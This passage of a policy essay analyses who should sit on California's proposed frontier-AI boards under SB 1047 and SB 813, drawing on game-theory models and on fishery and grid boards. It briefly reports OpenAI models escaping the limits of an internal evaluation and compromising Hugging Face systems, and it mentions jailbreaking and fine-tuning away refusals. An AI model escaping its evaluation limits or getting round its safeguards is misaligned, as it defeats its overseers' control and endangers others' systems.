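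If the board believed whatever number the member gave, the member would report 0.1 above the true danger level. The board knows this and discounts the number, so the member has a reason to exaggerate further, and precise claims stop being credible. The member can still credibly say whether the level is below or above 25.3. The board would then choose the middle of the remaining range, which is 25.15 if the member says "low" and 25.65 if the member says "high". When the true level is 25.3, the member wants the board to choose 25.4, which is equally far from both. The member therefore does better by saying "low" when the level is below 25.3 and "high" when it is above. The board learns only which side of 25.3 the level is on, which is much less than the member knows.

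If the member's bias is 0.25 or more, nothing the member says is credible. A bias of 0.25 means preferring a threshold about 1.8 times too high, which hardly seems extreme for someone whose company would escape regulation.

The example is harsher than real life. The other experts on the board could check some claims, and a member who served for years would want to keep their colleagues' trust. SB 1047's ban on financial interests might also have reduced the member's bias, but it would have excluded current employees with a stake in their company, who have the freshest knowledge. A legislature will therefore struggle to find an industry member who is both up to date and disinterested.

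SB 1047 weakened the remaining claim, that hearings and working groups would be worse, by giving industry a way to influence the agency's drafts without a seat. The version of SB 813 that became law goes further. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, according to the statute as reproduced by GovBuddy, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. Competitors can correct each other's claims about what is feasible, which a lone industry member can't do. The safety experts are important because the competitors may still agree on whatever would save them all money.

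A board member has some advantages over a working group. The member sees the whole package before the vote and can hear and answer other members' doubts on the spot, whereas an agency can ignore a working group's advice. But a nonvoting member could do all of this too, and the US Food and Drug Administration seats nonvoting industry members on some of its advisory committees. The need for industry knowledge is therefore a decent reason to have industry people present, but it gives little reason to let them vote. Giving them a vote needs another justification, such as protecting developers from a regulator that underestimates the cost of its rules.

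### How often one vote decides

One way to estimate the value of a member's vote is to calculate the chance that it changes the result. In a simple model, the board decides by simple majority, everyone votes, and each of the other members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. The member's vote then changes the result only when the others split evenly. On a board of five, the other four can vote in 16 ways, six of which are two-two splits, so the chance is 6/16, or 37.5%.

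| Board size | Ways the others can vote | Even splits | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 7 | 64 | 20 | 31.3% |
| 9 | 256 | 70 | 27.3% |

By this measure, Wiener's expansion of the board from five seats to nine cut the voting power of the industry member and the open-source member by the same amount, just over a quarter each.

The 27.3% figure assumes that each of the other eight members on a nine-seat board is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. If each had a 70% chance of approving it, they would split evenly only 13.6% of the time. If SB 1047's five experts always voted together, no other member's vote would ever change the outcome. A member's views also affect how often their vote is decisive, because an industry member who always wants the highest threshold is never the median member. The 27.3% is therefore probably too high for an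 industry member with predictable views and too low for a moderate one whose vote both sides need.

The model also leaves out persuasion. A member who changes one colleague's mind has moved two votes, and an industry member with a reputation for honesty might often persuade colleagues. Such a member's arguments before the vote could matter more than their own vote.

### The Homeland Security board

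The federal government briefly had an AI board made up mostly of industry executives. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. Thirteen members were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and those of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which run infrastructure that AI might damage. The other nine came from government, academia, research institutes and civil society, including civil rights groups.

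Critics complained that companies selling AI would advise the government on AI's dangers. They also pointed out that no member represented the open-source community, although some companies on the board published open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, said he had deliberately left out social media companies. This excluded Meta, at the time the best-known American developer of open-weight models, and so tilted the board toward closed developers, perhaps unintentionally.

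The board helped the department produce a voluntary framework in November 2024, which set out what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months, which was too short to show whether its many chief executives would have told the government things their companies preferred to keep private.

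## Who counts as the open-source community

SB 1047's final text would have given the open-source community a voting member on the Board of Frontier Models, but it did not define that community. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the seat in June 2024, explaining only that one of the governor's appointees should come from the community and that a mix of perspectives would help keep the regulator's work "fair and free of bias." The community has no membership list or elected leaders, so the governor would have had to decide who belonged to it.

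### Open source, open weights and training data

Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the instructions that programmers write, for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained the standard definition since 1998. AI models fit this definition badly because training, not a programmer, sets their weights (the numbers that determine a model's output). The weights don't show what data the developer used, and they aren't enough to repeat the training.

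Models can be more or less open. Open-weight developers sometimes attach conditions to their weights. Meta's license for Llama 3, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training code and data, so others with enough money could rebuild the model.

The Open Source Initiative published the first version of its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. To meet it, developers must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they need not release the data itself.

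| Kind of model | Weights | Free modification and sharing | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Published | Not always | Not required | Not required |
| "Open-source" in SB 1047, June 2024 | Published | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Open-source, according to the Open Source Initiative | Published | Required | Published | Detailed description required |
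| Fully open | Published | Usually allowed | Published | Published |

Some free-software advocates objected to the Initiative's definition, arguing that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model whose training data is secret. The Initiative replied that developers can't legally share some data, such as medical records. Meta thought the definition was too strict, since it excludes the Llama models. The free-software advocates are closer to what "open source" has always meant for software, but their definition would be a poor qualification for a board seat because hardly anyone who trains a frontier model publishes the data.

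The June text of SB 1047 had a simpler definition, under which an open-source model was one "made freely available and that may be freely modified and redistributed." Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, objected in an August 8 letter to Wiener, along with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which hosts models online. They pointed out that many developers release models with legal or technical limits meant to keep their use lawful and safe, and suggested that legislators work with a body such as the Open Source Initiative on a broader definition. Wiener's amendments a week later removed the definition. It had described models rather than people, so it would have given the governor only limited help in filling the seat.

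### What open-source developers objected to in 2024

The first complaint was about the March 2024 version of the bill, which required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown of their models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also called this a "kill switch." The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and many universities, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model as soon as someone else downloads it. Wiener (2024) answered in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the duty ended when a developer open-sourced the model.

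The bill took longer to make that clear. In early June it exempted models released under licenses that the parties had not negotiated individually, which trade groups found hard to interpret. The committee replaced that exemption with a simpler rule that covered only copies under the developer's control. It also specified that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model. The August amendments added the words "controlled by a developer" to the clause about the original model too.

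On August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on models that might be deleted, according to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service. By then, the wording that had caused this fear had changed, and the bill required no such deletion of copies on other people's machines. It did require cloud companies to be able to cut off any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, so a very large user of open weights could still have lost service.

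Liability for modified copies was a harder problem. In the March version, a model counted as hazardous even if its dangerous abilities appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor, whose developer can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. The comparison is fair about how little a developer can foresee, but it leaves out the scale of the harms the bill covered. *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted the "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

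The August amendments narrowed this liability. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and a harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it. Calvin explained that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. But the duty that mattered most to open-weight developers, the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, still covered modified copies.

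The third dispute was about when someone who adapts a model becomes responsible for it. In early June the bill set the threshold at 25% of the computing power used to train the original. The committee changed this to 3 × 10^25 operations and let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, objected that the division could change it so that small teams had to hire auditors. He also expected companies hostile to open source to lobby the five-member board, while unpaid contributors could not afford lobbyists.

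Wiener answered with the permanent $10 million floor on fine-tuning. A second, less noticed amendment meant that people took on duties only if their own fine-tuning reached the threshold. Without it, someone could have downloaded a model that others had already fine-tuned heavily, added a little more training, and unknowingly become a regulated developer.

### Who gained from the fine-tuning floor

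The fine-tuning threshold protected people who adapt models but did much less for those who release them, because the original developer generally stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone's fine-tuning passed the threshold.

The committee's staff doubted that any developer could carry that burden, and cited figures on how little data fine-tuning can take. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as much. The bill's threshold for fine-tuning, by contrast, was 30% of its threshold for training a new model. A change in behavior is usually harmless, but removing a model's refusals might not take much more work.

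A company that releases weights would want a low fine-tuning threshold, so that responsibility passes to others sooner, while the people who fine-tune its models would want a high one. Both groups belong to the open-source community by most definitions, and a single board member would have had to represent both when voting on the threshold.

Read literally, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would free the original developer from several duties for the cheap modifications that worried the staff. This was probably a drafting mistake. The developer could still have been liable for any harm that the original model materially enabled.

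The amendments did not win over the bill's open-source critics. Russell Wald of Stanford called them "more about optics than substance" in a statement to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The AI Alliance had asked for a workable exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, duties limited to what developers control, and specific exceptions for open-source releases. The committee removed the exemption, and Wiener limited the shutdown duty but not the duty to release safely. The final bill had no general exception for open-source releases. Before Newsom's decision, the AI Alliance said its concerns remained.

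After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still objected to the board's oversight of computing thresholds, on the grounds that the bill did not require the state to update them as AI proved safe. This was partly out of date, because the final bill did require yearly updates that reflected the scientific evidence, though it never said that the thresholds had to rise. The open-source member would have shared the power Mozilla was objecting to. Mozilla's August letter had asked for firm rules in the statute and for consultation but had not mentioned the seat, so Mozilla apparently valued a threshold the board couldn't change more than one of the board's nine votes.

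### The open-source advisory committee

Until August the bill also had an advisory committee on open-source AI, which the Frontier Model Division would have appointed. The June text gave it three jobs:

- issue guidelines for evaluating open-source models that could not cause critical harm;
- advise the legislature on incentives, such as tax credits, for developers of open-source models too small for the law to cover;
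- advise the division on future policies and legislation affecting open-source development.

The first two jobs had little to do with frontier regulation. They concerned harmless models and small ones, so only the third gave the committee a say on the rules that open-weight developers feared. (The legislative staff's summary of the bill also lists levying fees and setting the computing thresholds among the committee's tasks, but that is a formatting error. The bill gave those powers to the division.)

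The text set no size for the committee and no qualifications for its members. Still, a committee suited this community better than a single seat, because the division could have appointed a company engineer, a volunteer and a professor and heard where they disagreed. The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still contained both the definition and the committee. The August amendments removed both, along with the division. Calvin's overview of the amendments does not mention the committee, but without the division there was nobody to appoint it.

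### Five candidates for the seat

The Senate could have refused to confirm the governor's nominee. If it had confirmed the nominee, an opponent could have asked the attorney general for permission to challenge the member's right to the office, which California law calls a *quo warranto* action. A judge would have had no definition to apply and would probably have deferred to the governor. The contest would have been mainly political, and each of the following candidates would have faced different opponents.

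**An employee of a large company that releases weights.** An engineer who worked on Llama would have understood the release duty better than anyone else on this list, but would also have shared the employer's interest in publishing weights without answering for every modified copy. Closed developers could have complained that the industry now had two seats, and free-software advocates could have objected that Llama isn't open source. The bill's ban on financial interests would probably have limited the choice to former employees. The company might also have stopped publishing weights during the member's term, and the bill had no provision for the seat in that case.

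**An unpaid maintainer of a software library** is the most obvious member of the community in the older sense, and would have spoken for the volunteers who write the tools that everyone else uses. But SB 1047 regulated models, not libraries, so the maintainer would have had few duties under the law, and might never have trained anything large. Companies that release weights could fairly have objected that the member had never faced the decision the board was regulating. The bill also provided no salary, so a volunteer with a day job might have struggled to serve.

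**An academic who publishes models.** Academics want models they can study and modify, and researchers and students at seven University of California campuses opposed the bill partly because they feared it would discourage open releases. An academic might be the most independent of the five. But the August bill already gave the Speaker of the Assembly two seats for academics with AI expertise, so this appointment would have added a third academic. Start-ups and volunteers could have complained that the governor had given their seat to another university.

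An officer of a foundation such as Mozilla or the Open Source Initiative would know the policy arguments and could consult many developers, but would also carry the foundation's views and perhaps those of its funders. Mozilla has for years earned most of its revenue from Google, a frontier developer that pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, although Mozilla presents itself as an opponent of Big Tech. Developers could have contested the appointment because they never chose Mozilla to speak for them. Others could have contested it because the bill barred members from taking instructions, which would have made it awkward for the officer to defend an employer's published position.

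**The founder of a start-up built on other people's open weights** needs a steady supply of good free models and wants somebody else to be responsible for them. Start-ups that depend on open weights far outnumber the companies that release frontier models. Yet the founder may never have published any code or weights. Maintainers could have called the founder a customer of open source, and anyone could have pointed out that the founder also qualified for the industry seat.

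Some people fit both the industry and open-source categories. Howard, who wrote to legislators about the bill, ran an AI company, taught free courses, and had written a popular free software library and co-authored influential research. Howard submitted the comments personally and not for the company, and the board would have expected a similar separation from its members. It would have been hard to say which of these roles the seat was meant for.

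Legislators could have avoided much of this by specifying what the member must have done, for example by requiring someone who had helped release a model with public weights in the previous five years and did not work for a regulated developer. That would admit the academic and a former company engineer, and exclude the founder who had only used other people's models. It would also exclude most library maintainers, which many in the community would resent, but the requirement fits the board's intended work.

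### Open-weight developers in late 2026

In 2024 it was easy to imagine an American employee of an American open-weight developer representing the open-source community. The AI Alliance could cite Meta's Llama 3, which had more than a million downloads and over 600 derivatives on Hugging Face, and a large model from Databricks, another American company. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models.

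A governor would be unlikely to appoint an employee of one of those companies, so the open-source member would probably represent Californians who download and adapt foreign models, and less often the people who train them. The start-up founder would be a more typical representative than in 2024, and the board would lack firsthand knowledge of how the leading open-weight developers work.

It is also unclear how much control the board would have had over those developers. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) explained that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. A Chinese developer with no business there could publish weights that anyone in the state could download. The $100 million cost floor might have excluded others. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final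 training run for its V3 model had cost less than $6 million in computing, although newer models may have cost far more.

Strict rules could then bind American open-weight developers but not their strongest foreign competitors. An open-source member would have good reason to raise this, and the argument is stronger now than in 2024. The foreign models could still be unsafe, though. A safety expert on the same board could reply that if the state can't reach the developer, it should focus more on the cloud companies and large users it can reach.

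Legislators left the open-source seat out of SB 813's commission in 2026 rather than trying to update it, and nobody seems to have objected publicly. The 2024 objections were about duties and penalties for developers, whereas SB 813's standards were voluntary and addressed to auditors, so open-weight developers had much less reason to object.

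## How industry and open-source members agree, divide and bargain

If the governor had filled SB 1047's industry seat with someone from a closed developer, that member and the open-source member would have disagreed about some rules and opposed others together. Their disagreements could have helped the rest of the board, because each could have checked the other's claims, but they usually wouldn't have done this for rules they both opposed.

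The table compares the likely interests of industry and open-source members on five issues. The board would have voted directly on the first two, but only on state guidance about the other three.

| Issue | Closed developer | Open-source member | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | Gains little from a higher threshold once its own models are far above it | Wants high thresholds, especially for fine-tuning | Mostly rivals |
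| Audit duties | Wants cheap audits that protect trade secrets | Wants cheap audits that small teams can afford | Mostly allies |
| Tests before release | Wants credit for the filters and monitoring around its model | Wants tests that don't assume control after release | Allies on cost, rivals on method |
| Limits on releasing weights | Gains customers if open rivals must hold back | Wants few limits | Rivals |
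| Responsibility for modified copies | Can watch customers who modify its model on its own machines | Wants responsibility to pass to whoever does the modifying | Mostly rivals |

### What each side has asked for

If the state doubled the compute threshold, a closed developer that trains with ten times the current threshold would still have to comply, while some smaller competitors, including some that release their weights, would be exempt. This gives the closed developer a reason to oppose the increase, but closed developers don't all act on that reasoning. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. The industry member's votes could therefore have depended heavily on which company the member came from.

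The two sides have most in common on audits, because both would have to pay for them. But a $2 million audit would take 1% of a nonprofit open-weight lab's $200 million budget and only 0.02% of a closed company's $10 billion in revenue. A large closed developer might therefore accept an expensive audit that an open-weight competitor would resist.

Seemingly neutral rules on testing before release can favor closed developers. Under the June 2024 text published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. They also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. This is harder for a developer whose model runs on other people's computers, because that developer lacks the logs of customer activity that a closed developer has.

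Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety tests of both open and closed models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Open-source researchers have questioned whether such tests are good enough to base a law on. The University of California academics who opposed SB 1047 also called AI risk forecasting and capability assessment unscientific, CalChamber reported. The federal government's framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only the most powerful closed systems, according to an NDTV opinion article, *The Great AI Rift*. An open-source member would probably like that scope, but an industry member could fairly call it lopsided.

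The sharpest public dispute has been over releasing model weights. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials in Washington began considering restrictions. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed an open letter defending open weights, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined within days. Anthropic was then the only leading closed developer that had not signed.

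Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, but that it is difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. Masnick thought Anthropic was opposing a ban while asking for rules that would remove what makes the models useful. So in public at least, closed developers and open-source advocates disagree less about a ban than about the conditions placed on open-weight models, and a board would have spent most of its time on those conditions.

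Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells most of the chips that people need to run downloaded models, as NDTV points out. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts competitors that charge for access. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but that closed developers are also commercially vulnerable (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A September report by Mozilla put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

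The two members would agree about liability for some kinds of misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2024 that SB 1047 could hold a developer liable even when an outsider had jailbroken its model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). Closed models can be jailbroken as easily as open ones, so both members would want to limit that liability. They would disagree about copies whose weights someone has changed, because only the open-weight developer lets outsiders change them.

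### Consulting two biased experts

Crawford and Sobel's model showed that a board can learn only a little from one expert with a known bias, such as an industry member who always wants a higher threshold. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether consulting a second expert helps. In their model, a decision-maker hears from two informed experts in turn and knows how each is biased. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker can always do as well with just one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps. Even then, the experts don't reveal everything they know if each speaks only once, but they may if the decision-maker allows a rebuttal.

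A simpler example shows why direction matters. Suppose each kind of model has a danger score from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. The industry member and the open-source member know the score, but the neutral members don't. Each informed member can only recommend for or against a rule.

For example, the neutral members would want a limit on releasing weights if the score were above 5. The industry member, whose company gains when open competitors hold back, would want one above 3, and the open-source member only above 7. If the industry member advises against a limit, the score must be below 3, because otherwise that member would have asked for one. If the open-source member advises in favor, the score must be above 7. The neutral members can therefore safely follow the two when they agree. When they disagree, the score is between 3 and 7 and the board should investigate.

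An audit duty that both sides would pay for works differently. Suppose the score now measures how much good the audits would do, and the neutral members again support the rule when the score is above 5. The industry member supports it only above 7, and the open-source member only above 8 because audits burden small developers more.

| Rule | Both advise against | They disagree | Both advise in favor |
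|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on releasing weights | Score below 3, so no limit | Score from 3 to 7, so investigate | Score above 8 or not, it exceeds 7, so adopt the limit |
| Audit duty | Score below 7, so the rule may or may not be worthwhile | Score from 7 to 8, so adopt the rule | Score above 8, so adopt the rule |

On audits, a joint "no" would be wrong whenever the score was between 5 and 7, which is two-sevenths of the times the board heard it. The open-source member objects every time the industry member does, so its advice adds nothing useful. To avoid mistakes, the board would have to investigate 70% of cases whether it heard from both members or only the industry member. On release limits, hearing from both members instead of one cuts that share from 70% to 40%.

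The neutral members learn more from someone's support for a rule when the rule would hurt that person. Amodei's call for mandatory tests is better evidence than a call to restrict only open weights would be, because Anthropic would have to test its own models too. The evidence is still imperfect, since the tests might burden open-weight competitors more than Anthropic.

The example assumes that both members know how dangerous a model is, which may not be true. If researchers have missed a danger, the two may sincerely agree and both be wrong. Neutral members also have to know each member's biases. They could badly misread an industry member whose company was planning to publish its own weights, as Meta did in August 2026 after launching a closed flagship model in April.

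### Why a board might want advocates

Krishna and Morgan assume that their experts already have the facts. Often someone has to find them first, and Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it can be better to give that job to two people with opposite aims than to one impartial researcher.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models a choice between a change in one direction, a change in the other, and no change. Evidence for one side alone justifies a change, but evidence for both sides cancels out. In the model, the decision-maker can't write a contract that pays for effort or evidence, so any reward must depend on the decision. A researcher who finds strong evidence on both sides therefore earns no more than one who finds nothing.

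Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and finds evidence 40% of the time. A single researcher who earns a bonus whenever the rule changes has a 40% chance of the bonus after searching one side. Searching both sides raises that to only 48%, the chance of finding evidence on exactly one side. The bonus must be worth at least 12.5 units of effort to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the researcher can expect to earn the equivalent of 6 units for 2 units of effort.

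Hiring two advocates costs less than hiring a single researcher to search both sides. Each advocate earns a bonus only if the rule moves in their favor, which happens 24% of the time, when they find evidence and their opponent doesn't. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search, and together they can expect to earn 2 units, exactly the cost of their work. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind could persuade the single researcher to search both sides.

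Members of SB 1047's board with a stake in the outcome would have had a reason to look for evidence, even though their pay would not have depended on their votes. An open-source member could point out that OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, as Tom's Hardware recounts, which counts against the argument that closed models stay under their developers' control. An industry member could cite tests in Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* in which leading Chinese open-weight models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Both facts are useful to a board deciding on release limits, and an impartial member with another job might not have found either.

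The model also bears on whether board members should search at the same time or in turn. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, an early discovery by one can discourage the other, who can now achieve no more than a draw. The decision-maker can keep both working by also paying for a draw, but that costs more. Having them search in turn costs less, but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. On release limits, a draw means that developers may keep publishing weights, so the open-source member would have a good reason to keep searching even when a draw is the best result available.

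Advocacy works poorly for audits because neither the industry member nor the open-source member wants to find evidence in favor of them. The board would have to give that job to its staff or a safety expert. SB 1047's independence rules also fit badly with using members as advocates, because they would have made members less biased but also given them less reason to look for evidence. Legislators who want advocates would probably do better to let outside groups submit evidence and have independent members judge it.

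### Trading favors

Two rivals who serve together for years can also make deals. Suppose a release limit would leave the open-source side 6 units worse off and the industry side 2 units better off. A second rule, giving outside researchers access to test closed models, would leave industry 5 units worse off and the open-source side 1 unit better off. Normally each member would argue for the rule that hurts the other. But if both rules passed, industry would lose 3 units overall and the open-source side would lose 5, so both sides do better if they agree to drop both rules.

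The public may lose two good rules through such a deal. The neutral members would also hear the industry member advise against a release limit and wrongly take that as proof that the danger was low. California's open-meeting law would not have prevented the deal, because it forbids a majority of a state board to settle business in private but allows two members out of nine to talk.

Some deals between the two sides would benefit the public, especially deals made openly. The Manhattan Institute proposes one for Congress. Closed developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, developers that accepted this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Open-source developers would get better American models to build on, and the evaluation would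 give the public a safeguard that a private deal might leave out. But a state board with power only over thresholds, audits and guidance could not offer antitrust protection, so it would have less to bargain with.

### Could the open-source member guard against capture?

A more ambitious argument for the seat is that an outsider can stop a regulator and an industry from becoming too close. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the general case in *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that regulators and companies cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and know each other well, but that the same conditions make capture and corruption easier. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they prosecuted less when they regulated few companies in a single industry and hired many inspectors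 from it. A frontier AI regulator would probably also oversee few companies in one industry and hire many of its inspectors from them.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group as a third party. The group could see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute the company if the regulator won't.

Letting other groups enforce the law makes capturing the agency more expensive. If lax enforcement is worth $10 million to a company and winning over the agency costs $3 million, capture is worth the money. But if three groups can also enforce the law, and each would also cost $3 million to win over, the company would have to spend $12 million, more than lax enforcement is worth, because any group it missed could still take it to court. Some activists can't be won over at any price, which makes the strategy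 riskier still.

The third party can be self-interested. *Responsive Regulation* suggests that car rental companies could monitor the quality of cars, and flour millers the price of wheat. In a note to *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite add that where the state regulates only the dominant company in an industry, its unregulated competitors may be the best guards. This is the most promising argument for an open-source seat, because small open-source developers below SB 1047's thresholds would have had good reason to expose a regulator that favored the big closed companies.

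Yet the seat met few of the conditions. The member would have sat on the board and voted, which is more than many public interest groups get. But the bill gave board members no express right to see everything the agency saw, and it let the attorney general, not the member, bring cases against developers. The theory also needs a group whose members can replace a representative who betrays them, but the governor would have chosen the open-source member, and the community could not have voted that person out.

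Another obstacle was that SB 1047 gave the open-source member no budget for experts. *Responsive Regulation* warns that the arrangement fails when the weaker party lacks power and information, and recommends public funding for technical advisers.

The deepest problem is that the open-source member would have sided with industry on audits and on much else that cost open-weight developers money. In Ayres and Braithwaite's account, industry pulls enforcement below the standard the state wants and the third party pulls it back up. SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, so a group speaking for the potential victims would fit the theory better. The open-source member could still have guarded against rules that favored closed companies, a narrower but useful job.

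The theory has weak support. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it held. They also discussed a study of workplace safety in 34 American states, which found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. They replied that poor enforcement might have prompted workers to complain, and that filing complaints gives workers far less power than a seat at the table. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argued that they had not taken the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version, with one group at the table, for enforcing settled rules. They thought it too narrow for writing new rules, the process that SB 1047's board would have overseen.

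### Fishery councils

The United States has long used boards of rivals to help manage fishing. In 1976, Congress created eight regional councils to write fishing plans for federal waters, which the secretary of commerce must approve before they take effect. Their voting members include state and federal fishery officials and people the secretary chooses from lists that governors submit. The law requires the secretary to balance commercial and recreational fishers as far as practicable. In a 2003 study, Thomas Okey found that the two groups held most of the appointed seats, leaving few for anyone else.

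The fishery councils have an unusually permissive recusal rule. A member may vote on a decision that affects their own business unless they stand to gain far more than others in the same part of the fishery. Federal regulations generally bar a member from voting if their business accounts for more than 10% of the harvest, the processing or the vessels. A commercial fisher can vote to give all commercial fishers a bigger share of the catch. The same test would exclude far more people in frontier AI, where a handful of companies do most of the training.

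Commercial and recreational fishers compete for shares of the catch. In 2015 the Gulf of Mexico fishery council voted to raise the recreational share of red snapper from 49% to 51.5%. Commercial fishers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge struck down the change as unfair to them. The council's members did not settle the dispute among themselves, but both sides had good reason to put their evidence on record.

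Commercial and recreational fishers have more in common on the total catch, since a lower limit usually hurts both at first. Recreational fishers may still prefer more and bigger fish in the water. The New England fishery council allowed heavy fishing of cod for years while scientists warned that the stocks were shrinking. In 2006 Congress barred the councils from setting annual catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommended, but members still decide how to divide the catch.

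The two-expert model roughly supports this approach of letting rivals argue where their interests conflict and relying on independent experts where the rivals agree. Overfishing has become less common since the 2006 law, but the law is only one possible reason. Congress had already set deadlines in 1996 for rebuilding depleted stocks, and data and enforcement improved too. New England's cod have not recovered even with stricter limits, perhaps partly because of warming water.

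Researchers have also looked for signs of capture in how council members vote, but votes are hard to interpret. A commercial fisher who votes for a cut may have spent months arguing it down from a larger one.

### Two electric grid operators

The operator of most of California's high-voltage grid began in 1998 with a board of about two dozen stakeholders, including utilities, power sellers, large customers and consumer groups. When wholesale prices rose sharply in the summer of 2000, the board, though divided, acted against the sellers by cutting its price cap from $750 per megawatt-hour to $500 and then to $250. Federal regulators nonetheless concluded that a board of interested parties could not govern the market well, and in December they ordered its replacement. In January 2001 California's legislature replaced it with five members appointed by the governor.

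The crisis had causes beyond the old board. A drought had reduced hydroelectric power, natural gas had become expensive, and a freeze on retail prices kept the largest utilities from passing on their costs. Enron and other traders also manipulated the market. Rolling blackouts continued under the new board in March and May, and prices came down only around the time federal regulators imposed wider price controls in June. The new members had conflicting loyalties too. The state had begun buying electricity for the failing utilities, so the governor who appointed them also led one of the market's largest buyers.

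Texas kept a mixed board for longer. Until 2021 its grid operator, ERCOT, had 16 directors. Five had no ties to the industry, six came from different parts of the electricity business, and three represented consumers. The other two were ERCOT's chief executive and the chair of the state utility commission, who had no vote. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to more than four million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. Legislators responded by replacing the industry directors with eight independent ones, chosen by a committee that the state's top political leaders appoint.

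The old board is a poor explanation for the blackouts, too. Federal investigators mainly blamed frozen equipment at power plants and failures in the natural gas supply. After a similar storm in 2011, federal officials had urged Texas companies to prepare for cold weather, but the power to require it belonged to the state's legislators and utility commission, not ERCOT's directors. The grid got through a severe freeze in December 2022 without rolling blackouts, but by then a separate 2021 law had required power plants to prepare for winter. Because Texas changed the board and the rules in the same year, it is hard to tell from the better result whether independent directors did a better job than rivals had.

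## Who appoints members and who can remove them

When California and Texas replaced the boards of their grid operators, legislators changed who chose the directors as well as who could serve. Four powers determine who controls a board: nominating members, confirming or rejecting nominees, removing members early, and choosing the executive officer who runs the board from day to day. One official can hold all four, or a legislature can divide them.

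### The governor's hold on SB 1047's board

SB 1047's final text would have let the governor nominate five of the nine members, including the industry member and the open-source member, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee, a group of five senators, would have picked the other four without confirmation.

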